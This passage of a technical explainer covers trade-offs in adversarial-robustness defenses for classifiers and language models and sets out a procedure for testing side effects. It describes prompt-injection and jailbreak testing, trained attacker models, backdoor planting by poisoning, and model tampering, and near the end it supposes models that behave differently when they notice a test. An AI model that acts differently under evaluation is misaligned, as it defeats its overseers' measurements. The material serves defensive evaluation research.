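| Against both | 71.7% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Models trained against both attacks did worse on each than models trained against that attack alone. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against both was right 61.1% of the time when the attacker could choose the better attack for each image, but 66.2% should have been possible without a trade-off. The loss was larger on MNIST, where the training also covered a third type of attack. The model trained against all three scored 52.4% against the best of them, while models trained against a single attack scored at least 71.8% against that attack.

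None of these models was clearly more vulnerable than the undefended one. On MNIST, training against small changes left accuracy against the other attack at about 12%, so the protection did not extend to that attack. On CIFAR-10, training against either attack helped against both. The undefended models already failed almost every time, so a defense could hardly make them worse. In these experiments, the trade-off is the robustness lost when one model is trained against both attacks. But Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier studies in which resistance to one attack increased vulnerability to another.

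The combined CIFAR-10 models classified all their training images correctly, even under attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these models may have memorized more because they couldn't learn features that withstand both attacks. If so, the trade-off between two evasion attacks could also worsen the privacy risk that adversarial training creates.

Training against two attacks also did not protect fully against a mixture of them. An MNIST model trained against small changes and rotations scored 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one type of attack, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

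### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training assumes that a small change never alters the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when this is false. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A model that has learned to ignore changes of that size still labels the image a 3.

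Write f(x) for the model's label and O(x) for the label that people would give. In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker finds an altered image x* for which

f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).

In an invariance attack, the situation is reversed:

f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of an image. A model trained to ignore all changes up to some limit will mislabel that altered image if the limit is above ε*. If the limit is below ε*, the model can still fail on larger changes that people would consider harmless. Choosing a different limit doesn't help if some harmless changes are larger than some that alter the correct label. A better measure of size would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always agrees with people is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

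To test this, they altered 100 MNIST digits without using any of the models under test. For each digit, a program found a similar training image of another digit and copied some of the differences. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and normal digits. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human majority, counting only the images that most people gave a new label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

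| Change | Images | Undefended model | Five defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55 | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 each | 21 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 each | 37 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

Every defended model did worse than the undefended one on all three sets. The second set has only 21 images, so some of the differences there could be chance, but in the first set even the smallest difference is about 2.5 standard errors. All the models were tested on the same images and labeled 99% of normal digits correctly, so neither unequal attack effort nor a general loss of accuracy explains this real increase in vulnerability.

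One model was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of test images correctly when no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the image is altered.

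As Tramèr and colleagues trained models to withstand larger changes, the models agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even training against changes of less than 0.1 made a model more vulnerable than the undefended one.

The proposed explanation is that a clean dataset contains crude patterns that are robust and useful. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Rotating and shifting the training images made such patterns less useful and brought the models' judgments closer to people's. But models that were also trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended model.

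A similar problem may affect language models. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved material can make it ignore text the user wants it to read. For example, StruQ models skipped the second of two questions.

### Training against several attacks

Later methods have reduced the trade-off involved in resisting several attacks at once. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes a single attack that tries three kinds of change at each step and keeps the one that increases the model's error most. Models trained against this attack reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all three kinds of change, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. This result isn't comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1%, because they set different limits on the attacker.

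These methods still require the developer to know the attacks in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead studies how to update a model when a new type of attack appears. *RAMP* (2024) trains against several kinds of input change and measures accuracy against unseen attacks and ordinary image damage such as blurring.

The trade-off hasn't disappeared. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce it, reports that protection against small changes to every pixel still typically weakens protection against changes with a limited Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares). *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the field and finds that new training objectives have improved only slightly on ordinary adversarial training. Larger models and combinations of models can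 help, but they require too much computing to be practical. These findings don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for real images.

### Possible causes in language models

The table compares the classifier results with the main causes researchers have proposed for language models. "Intervention" means researchers changed the proposed cause itself and measured the effect. Training a model with a defense doesn't count if the training changes many things at once.

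| Proposed cause | Clearest case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two attacks require opposite features | No classifier resists both attackers on the artificial data | Proof |
| The model ignores meaningful changes | Robust digit classifiers miss a 3 that has become a 5 | Intervention |
| The model learns surface cues | A StruQ model deleted an account when the request mentioned routine testing | Correlation |
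| Refusal depends on few internal directions | Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal, and removing it may have become easier | Correlation, possibly chance |
| Attackers redirect knowledge of harm | Better judgment of harm made Posterior Attack more successful in two models | Intervention |
| Defensive responses leak information | An output filter revealed private keys that the model had never seen | Intervention |
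| Attackers provoke defensive responses | Short planted text made Llama Guard reject harmless requests | Intervention |
| Two risks share internal components | Restoring certain neurons partly reversed an increase in misuse | Intervention in selected cases |

The evidence is strongest where a filter leaks information or an attacker provokes its response, because removing the filter also removes the vulnerability. The evidence is weaker where the vulnerability comes from the model's own caution rather than a filter, because the studies had no version of the model without safety training for comparison. Duddu and colleagues propose memorization as an underlying cause in classifiers, but it mainly explains why some defenses reveal training data.

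The causes can also operate together. A model could learn to refuse certain words, for example, and represent that refusal in a single direction.

### Other explanations for the same results

A defense that damages a model's general ability may also damage its ability to refuse. The StruQ version of Llama-3-8B produced a malformed first action on 69.1% of harmless agent tasks, and Li and Zhao's attack test would count such malformed replies as successful attacks. The SecAlign version produced no malformed first actions but refused even fewer of the selected attacks, so malformed output can't explain its result.

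Loss of ability is a less likely explanation for the results of Hoang et al. and Meng et al., because their models lost little or no general knowledge.

Differences between the 30 models may have produced a misleading correlation. Hoang and colleagues avoided this problem by also changing the judgment of individual models, and the attack became clearly more successful in two of the four they changed.

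Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments show how much the choice of attack can matter. The table gives accuracy with and without training against small changes, under attacks with the same limit on total change.

| Attack | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the model's answers | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| Follows the model's gradient | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| Best of all attacks for each image | 12.4% | 12.1% |

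The defense would seem very harmful to testers who used only the first attack and very helpful to those who used only the second. When the best attack was used for each image, the defense made no difference. The defended model had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, so changing one slightly doesn't affect the output. The gradient therefore doesn't show the attacker which pixels to change, even though a larger change would work.

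The same error could affect language-model tests that use a fixed set of prompts, but it can't affect the theorem, which covers every classifier, or the finding that the filter leaked private keys the model had never seen.

The small difference that Abbas and colleagues found after latent adversarial training could plausibly be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap considerably.

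### What each cause predicts

If two attacks really require opposite features, more data and better training can't remove the trade-off; only new information or a tighter limit on the attacker can. In the proof, a classifier that knew which attacker had altered the input could tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, Li and Zhao argue for checking who authorized an agent's actions.

The surface-cue explanation predicts that adding typical attack words to an attack will make the model refuse it, even if the attacker's goal is the same. There is some evidence for this. Meta-SecAlign failed to refuse 53.4% of direct harmful requests, but only 2.8% of prompts meant to remove its restrictions, which tend to contain familiar attack words. However, Li and Zhao don't report these figures separately for the undefended model, which may have shown the same difference.

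The surface-cue and redirected-knowledge explanations lead to opposite predictions about teaching a model to judge harm better. The training should make the model safer if it relies on surface cues, but more vulnerable, at least to attacks that ask it to evaluate harm, if attackers are exploiting its judgment. A researcher could test both predictions by running disguised requests and Posterior Attack on the models that Hoang and colleagues trained. Disguised requests might succeed less often and Posterior Attack more often, in which case each explanation would be right about a different attack.

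Concentrating refusal in fewer directions should most help attackers who can change the model's internal activity. Unlike other explanations, this one predicts that spreading refusal over more directions will make it harder to remove, even if the model's judgment of harm stays the same. Labunets's experiment with varied refusals supports this prediction in one small model, but it doesn't show that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal and makes it easier to remove.

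A leak from a filter should persist after any amount of safety training and disappear when the filter is turned off. A more accurate filter can leak more, because an attacker can infer more reliably from its decisions what is on its private list. Greater accuracy should reduce provoked responses, however, because a filter that made fewer mistakes would be harder to trigger with harmless text.

Shared components are the only cause in the table that would directly lead us to expect benefits as well as harm. Some neurons have opposite effects on two risks, so a defense that lowers one risk by changing them should raise the other. If the neurons affect both risks in the same way, changing them should lower both. In four cases where another risk rose substantially, Meng and colleagues found that the defense had changed the opposite-effect neurons 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as the same-effect neurons.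 In two cases where another risk fell, it had changed the same-effect neurons more, by factors of 1.12 and 1.22. This fits the prediction, but the last two differences are small, and the researchers chose the cases for detailed study instead of sampling them at random.

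## How could tests catch the trade-off before release?

A defense can affect other risks in so many ways that a developer can't work out its side effects from theory. The developer can use Duddu and colleagues' guideline to decide where to look, but has to test the model itself to find out whether an attack has become more successful. Suppose the developer of the hospital's email assistant has just trained it to resist prompt injection and wants to know what else has changed.

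### A procedure

1. Save the model as it was just before the defense, and keep everything else in the system the same.
2. List everyone who can reach the system, what they can see or change, and what they might want.
3. Choose attack classes that these people might use, including some that the defense was not built for.
4. For each class, set the largest acceptable increase and the number of attempts.
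5. Attack both versions with the same goals, access and budget, but optimize the attacks separately for each version.
6. Have people check some of the results from each version.
7. Report every class separately, including those where nothing changed.

For the hospital, the second step is the most informative. Anyone can email the assistant, staff can type requests, and a patient's employer might want to know whose records are in the training data. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see its text and the probabilities behind it, and those who see only its text. An employer who sees only text will find membership inference harder than one who also sees probabilities, so testers should give each imagined attacker the access that person would have.

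The developer should set the acceptable increase in attack success before seeing any results, because almost any increase can look tolerable once a release date is close. One limit won't suit every class. Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than five percentage points as normal variation in their experiments, but a rise from 1% to 5% would fall below that threshold even though the attack would succeed five times as often.

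Testers also need to check that the requests representing an attacker's goals are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten requests that an earlier study had used to represent banned political activity would clearly break the provider's policy if the model complied. On such a set, a defense that made a model refuse fewer harmless requests would seem to make it more dangerous.

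### Training a new attacker for each version

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows how to test different versions of a model against an attacker who spends the same effort on each. It compares two ways of training a model to behave the same whether or not its input contains an attack. One trains the model to produce the same output, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations just before it answers.

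To test prompt injection, the researchers trained a separate attacker against the undefended version and each defended version of five reasoning models. Each attacker was a small language model, rewarded when the target followed its planted instruction. It made about 19,200 attempts during training and then had eight tries at each of 108 new tasks.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B show why the new attackers were necessary. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the version trained on outputs and 29.6% against the version trained on activations. Newly trained attackers succeeded more often against the version trained on outputs, at 57.4% compared with 37.0% for the version trained on activations. That difference is about three standard errors, so a developer who relied on the fixed attacks would probably have picked the worse defense.

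The same test could not have revealed an increase in vulnerability, because the attackers already succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models, which left the rate no room to rise. Counting single tries instead of the best of eight, or giving the attacker a smaller budget, would leave more room for an increase.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *TamperBench* when they fine-tuned defended models to answer harmful requests. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores being worse. In one comparison, every model scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack, whatever its defense. Under a weaker attack, with fewer training steps and mostly harmless data, tuning one defense's settings lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, an improvement that the full-strength attack hid. Testers looking for increases in vulnerability should therefore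 try attacks of several strengths, including some that the undefended model usually withstands.

Giving attackers equal computing power doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. Shah and colleagues based their compute budget on when attackers stopped improving against undefended models. An attacker may learn more slowly against a defended model because it earns fewer rewards, and might still be improving when the budget runs out. Testers can check this by plotting attack success against effort for each version of the model. If only one curve has leveled off, the other attack needs to run longer before the two can be compared.

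Automated attackers also have settings that work better on some models than on others. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for each pair of attack and model, and ruled out any that lowered the model's score on an ability test by more than a tenth. This limit makes the comparison fairer, since an attack may stop one version from refusing but damage it too much to be useful to anyone. Testers should choose the settings on one set of goals and measure success on another, because the best of 40 results is partly due to luck.

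### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time before the defense and 10% afterward. The number of attempts needed on each version to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ is approximately

n = [a × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constant a is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, meaning that it reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The constant b is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With p₁ at 5% and p₂ at 10%, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 434 attempts per version.

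| True change in success rate | Attempts per version, one attack class | Attempts per version, 20 classes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 75 | 144 |
| 5% to 10% | 434 | 827 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,565 | 2,978 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,212 | 4,211 |

The last column corrects for the number of classes. If testers compare 20 classes at the 5% level and the defense changed nothing, they will get one false alarm on average, which is as likely to look like an improvement as an increase in risk. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a change in any class must be significant at the 0.25% level to count. With this correction, testers would need about 33,000 attempts in total to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in any of the 20 classes.

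Testers can reduce the amount of testing by screening all 20 classes at the 5% level and repeating the test, with new attempts, only for those that show an increase. Most false alarms will disappear the second time. But if each test has 80% power, both will detect a real increase only 64% of the time, so the second test should be larger than the first.

These numbers assume independent attempts. Ten tries at the same request are not independent, because some requests almost never succeed and others usually do. If there are m tries per request, and ρ measures how strongly results for the same request agree (from 0 to 1), then n attempts are worth only about

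n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten tries per request and ρ at 0.5, 434 attempts are worth about 79. More requests are therefore better than more tries at each, unless the aim is to measure what a persistent attacker can do.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a defense is harmless. Suppose an attack succeeds 22 times out of 434 before the defense and 32 times out of 434 afterward. The increase is 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 5.5. The difference could be due to chance, but the defense could also have raised the success rate by five points. If the developer had set a limit of three points, the defense would not have passed, because the interval extends beyond the limit. Ruling out small increases takes many attempts. If the true rate is 5% in both versions, the developer needs about 1,860 attempts on each to have an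 80% chance of ruling out a rise of two points.

### Repeated training runs and Amulet

All these attempts test only two models. Training involves chance, so another run of the same defense could produce a model with different weaknesses. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model by altering 6 of its 67,349 training examples. With no defense, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% over five training runs. A developer who trained the model only once with a defense and once without it could see the success rate rise by 30 percentage points even if the defense had no effect.

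Developers can measure how vulnerable a model is before release just by attacking it, without repeating the training. To find out whether the defense changed that vulnerability, they need several training runs with the defense and several without it. For a large model, they can start every run from the same point and repeat only the last stage of training.

Amulet, a software library by Waheed and colleagues, automates much of this work. It loads data, trains models, applies defenses, runs attacks and calculates the results in a standard format. It covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, inference of a person's hidden attributes, reconstruction of training data, inference about the whole dataset, and discrimination. The models range from small image classifiers to Llama-3.2-3B, which Amulet adapts to classify the sentiment of short texts.

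Amulet has no jailbreak or prompt injection attacks, and it usually has one attack per risk. It can't yet combine two defenses that both act during training. The hospital's developer could start with Amulet's membership attack, but would have to adapt it to a model that writes text.

The library's experiments show why tests need more than one level of attack. Training with differential privacy at a privacy budget of 1 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% when the attacker had altered 67 examples. With 3,367 altered examples, it cut the rate only from 100% to 98.6%. Testers who tried only one of these levels would have concluded either that privacy training nearly eliminates backdoors or that it hardly affects them.

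An automated test can still lack a proper baseline. Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, because copies of more strongly trained models often matched the originals more closely. But that experiment compares different strengths of adversarial training and leaves out the undefended model. A separate experiment in the same paper includes it and shows no sign of an increase on CIFAR-10, where a copy of the undefended model agreed with the original 86.5% of the time and copies of the adversarially trained models agreed with theirs between 79% and 87% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, there may be a small increase, from 92.9% without the defense to between 92% and 96% with it.

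### Errors by automated judges

For some classes of attack, testers can check the result against a known fact, such as whether a record was in the training data or whether an agent sent an email. For jailbreaks, they usually need an automated judge to decide whether an attack worked, and the judge's errors can be as large as the effect they want to measure.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. If a judge had a 5.8% false-positive rate and recognized 90% of real successes, true attack success rates of 5% and 10% would appear as about 10.0% and 14.2%. The smaller gap and higher rates would raise the number of attempts needed per version to detect the difference from 434 to about 940.

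That calculation assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. If the defense raises the judge's false-positive rate to 10.8%, an attack that really succeeds 5% of the time on each version will appear nearly five percentage points more successful on the defended version.

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula given earlier for the expected result:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

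Testers need to measure the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each version, so they have to pay people to label answers from both. Even with 200 labeled failures per version, the difference between the two false-positive rates has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If an attack rarely succeeds, it may be cheaper to have people check every answer that the judge flags. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the successes that the judge missed. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

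*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results than Mu. People labeled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and by the study's counts they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing, partly because the selection left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Accuracy also varied with the model that gave the answers. On answers to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model.

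Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict. The study didn't test defended models, but it points out that circuit breakers, which can turn harmful answers into nonsense, may make judging even harder.

### Looking for attacks nobody has planned

To allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, testers can try harsher attacks than they expect, much as engineers design a building to hold several times its intended load. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 65 models that had unlearned dangerous biology, comparing five attacks that change only the prompt with six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. On 64 of the models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

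The UK AI Security Institute also contributed prompt attacks that most of the authors couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. So this kind of tampering gives a fairly cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, even for a model whose weights will stay private. But all the models were derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and others may behave differently.

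Tampering is less suited to finding increases in vulnerability. Fine-tuning can undo the defense, so the defended and undefended versions may behave alike afterward even if the defended one was easier to attack before. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering, and most of the defended versions scored about the same. Che and colleagues' results also suggest gaps in what the tests cover. After the best attack on each, the strongest model from every unlearning method answered between 36% and 71% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 75% for the original model. Attacks that change only the activations leave the defense's training in place, so they may be more useful for comparing a model before and after the defense is added.

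Testers also need attacks that the developer hasn't seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the highest overall accuracy, did 57.2 points worse on the new prompts, while another filter did only 6.5 points worse. Qwen3Guard-8B may have learned the public prompts, but the new ones hid their purpose in a context and may simply have been harder. Writing new prompts and testing them on the model both before and after a defense is added would separate these explanations better than a single score.

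Tests should also include combined attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, but not fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt. Testing each attack separately would have missed this weakness.

### Comparing releases is not testing a defense

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are a natural place for results from before and after adding a defense. A comparison between a new release and the previous one shows customers whether upgrading will expose them to more risk. But the developer can't use it to identify which defense to fix, because the new model may have more parameters, different training data and several new defenses, and any of these could explain a change.

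Hossain and colleagues' results show that score differences between releases can be misleading. After tampering, the version of Qwen3-4B trained further to follow instructions gave less harmful answers than the basic version, scoring 0.76 on average instead of 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the versions with this training usually gave more harmful answers. They refused about as often as the basic versions, but their answers were better written and more useful. A reader who saw only the scores might blame Llama's safety training for a difference that came mainly from greater ability.

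To measure the effect of one defense, the developer can remove only that defense from the finished system. With four defenses, this means testing the complete system and four versions that each lack one defense. Finding every way the defenses affect each other would require testing all 16 combinations. The developer can easily switch off a filter, but not a defense that was mixed into months of training. In that case, the only practical baseline may be a smaller model trained with and without the defense.

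For each attack class, a useful report would give the success rate on each version of the model, a confidence interval for the difference, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and budget, and the judge's error rates on each version. It would also list the classes the developer tested, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that unclear definitions of success often make published rates hard to compare, and that researchers can seldom correct this afterward without detailed records. Developers should therefore keep the outcome of every attempt as well as the totals.

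### What the procedure can miss

Outsiders can run these tests on open models when the developer has released versions with and without the defense. With a commercial model, customers and government evaluators usually have only the finished product, so they can measure how vulnerable it is but not what the defense changed. A developer could let a trusted evaluator use the undefended version under supervision, or run the evaluator's attacks on both versions and return the results. The second option keeps the undefended model private, but the developer would see the attacks and could train later models against them.

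A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on the undefended model and 28% on the defended one, but both refuse whenever they notice that they are being tested. If the undefended model notices 10% of the time and the defended model 40%, the measured rates will be 18% and about 17%. The defense would seem to make the attack slightly less successful, when it actually raises the success rate by eight points. Testers can reduce this problem by imitating real use, with ordinary documents and working tools, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue. They also can't guess every trigger that might bring out hidden behavior.

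Testing twenty classes with a new attacker for each version would also take a lot of work, because it would mean training 40 attackers before any measurements began. A smaller set of varied attacks may provide most of the same information. Across Che and colleagues' 65 models, three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in the success of 11 attacks, and the sets that best predicted the worst result usually combined attacks from different families. But all 11 attacks were designed to recover the same knowledge, so the finding supports running fewer attacks for one goal, not skipping tests for other goals such as membership inference.

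### A smaller set of tests

A developer with little time can start with the side effects that earlier research makes most plausible for the defense in question.

| Defense | What to test first |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts that ask the model to judge harm; planted text that provokes refusals |
| Adversarial training of a classifier | Membership inference; backdoors with small triggers |
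| Unlearning | Harmless questions that contain forgotten terms; attacks that compare the old and new versions |
| Training against prompt injection | Harmful requests from the user; attempts to extract the system prompt |
| Rewriting prompts to stop jailbreaks | Plainly worded harmful requests |
| Filters | Attempts to discover private data that the filter uses; harmless requests altered to trigger it |

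The hospital's developer would run the two tests for prompt-injection training and add one for membership inference, because the model learned from patient records. With three classes and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 580 attempts per version in each class, or 3,480 in total. If that is too many, about 75 attempts per version can check a single class for a rise from 5% to 20%. The developer would then have to report that the test could have missed a smaller increase.
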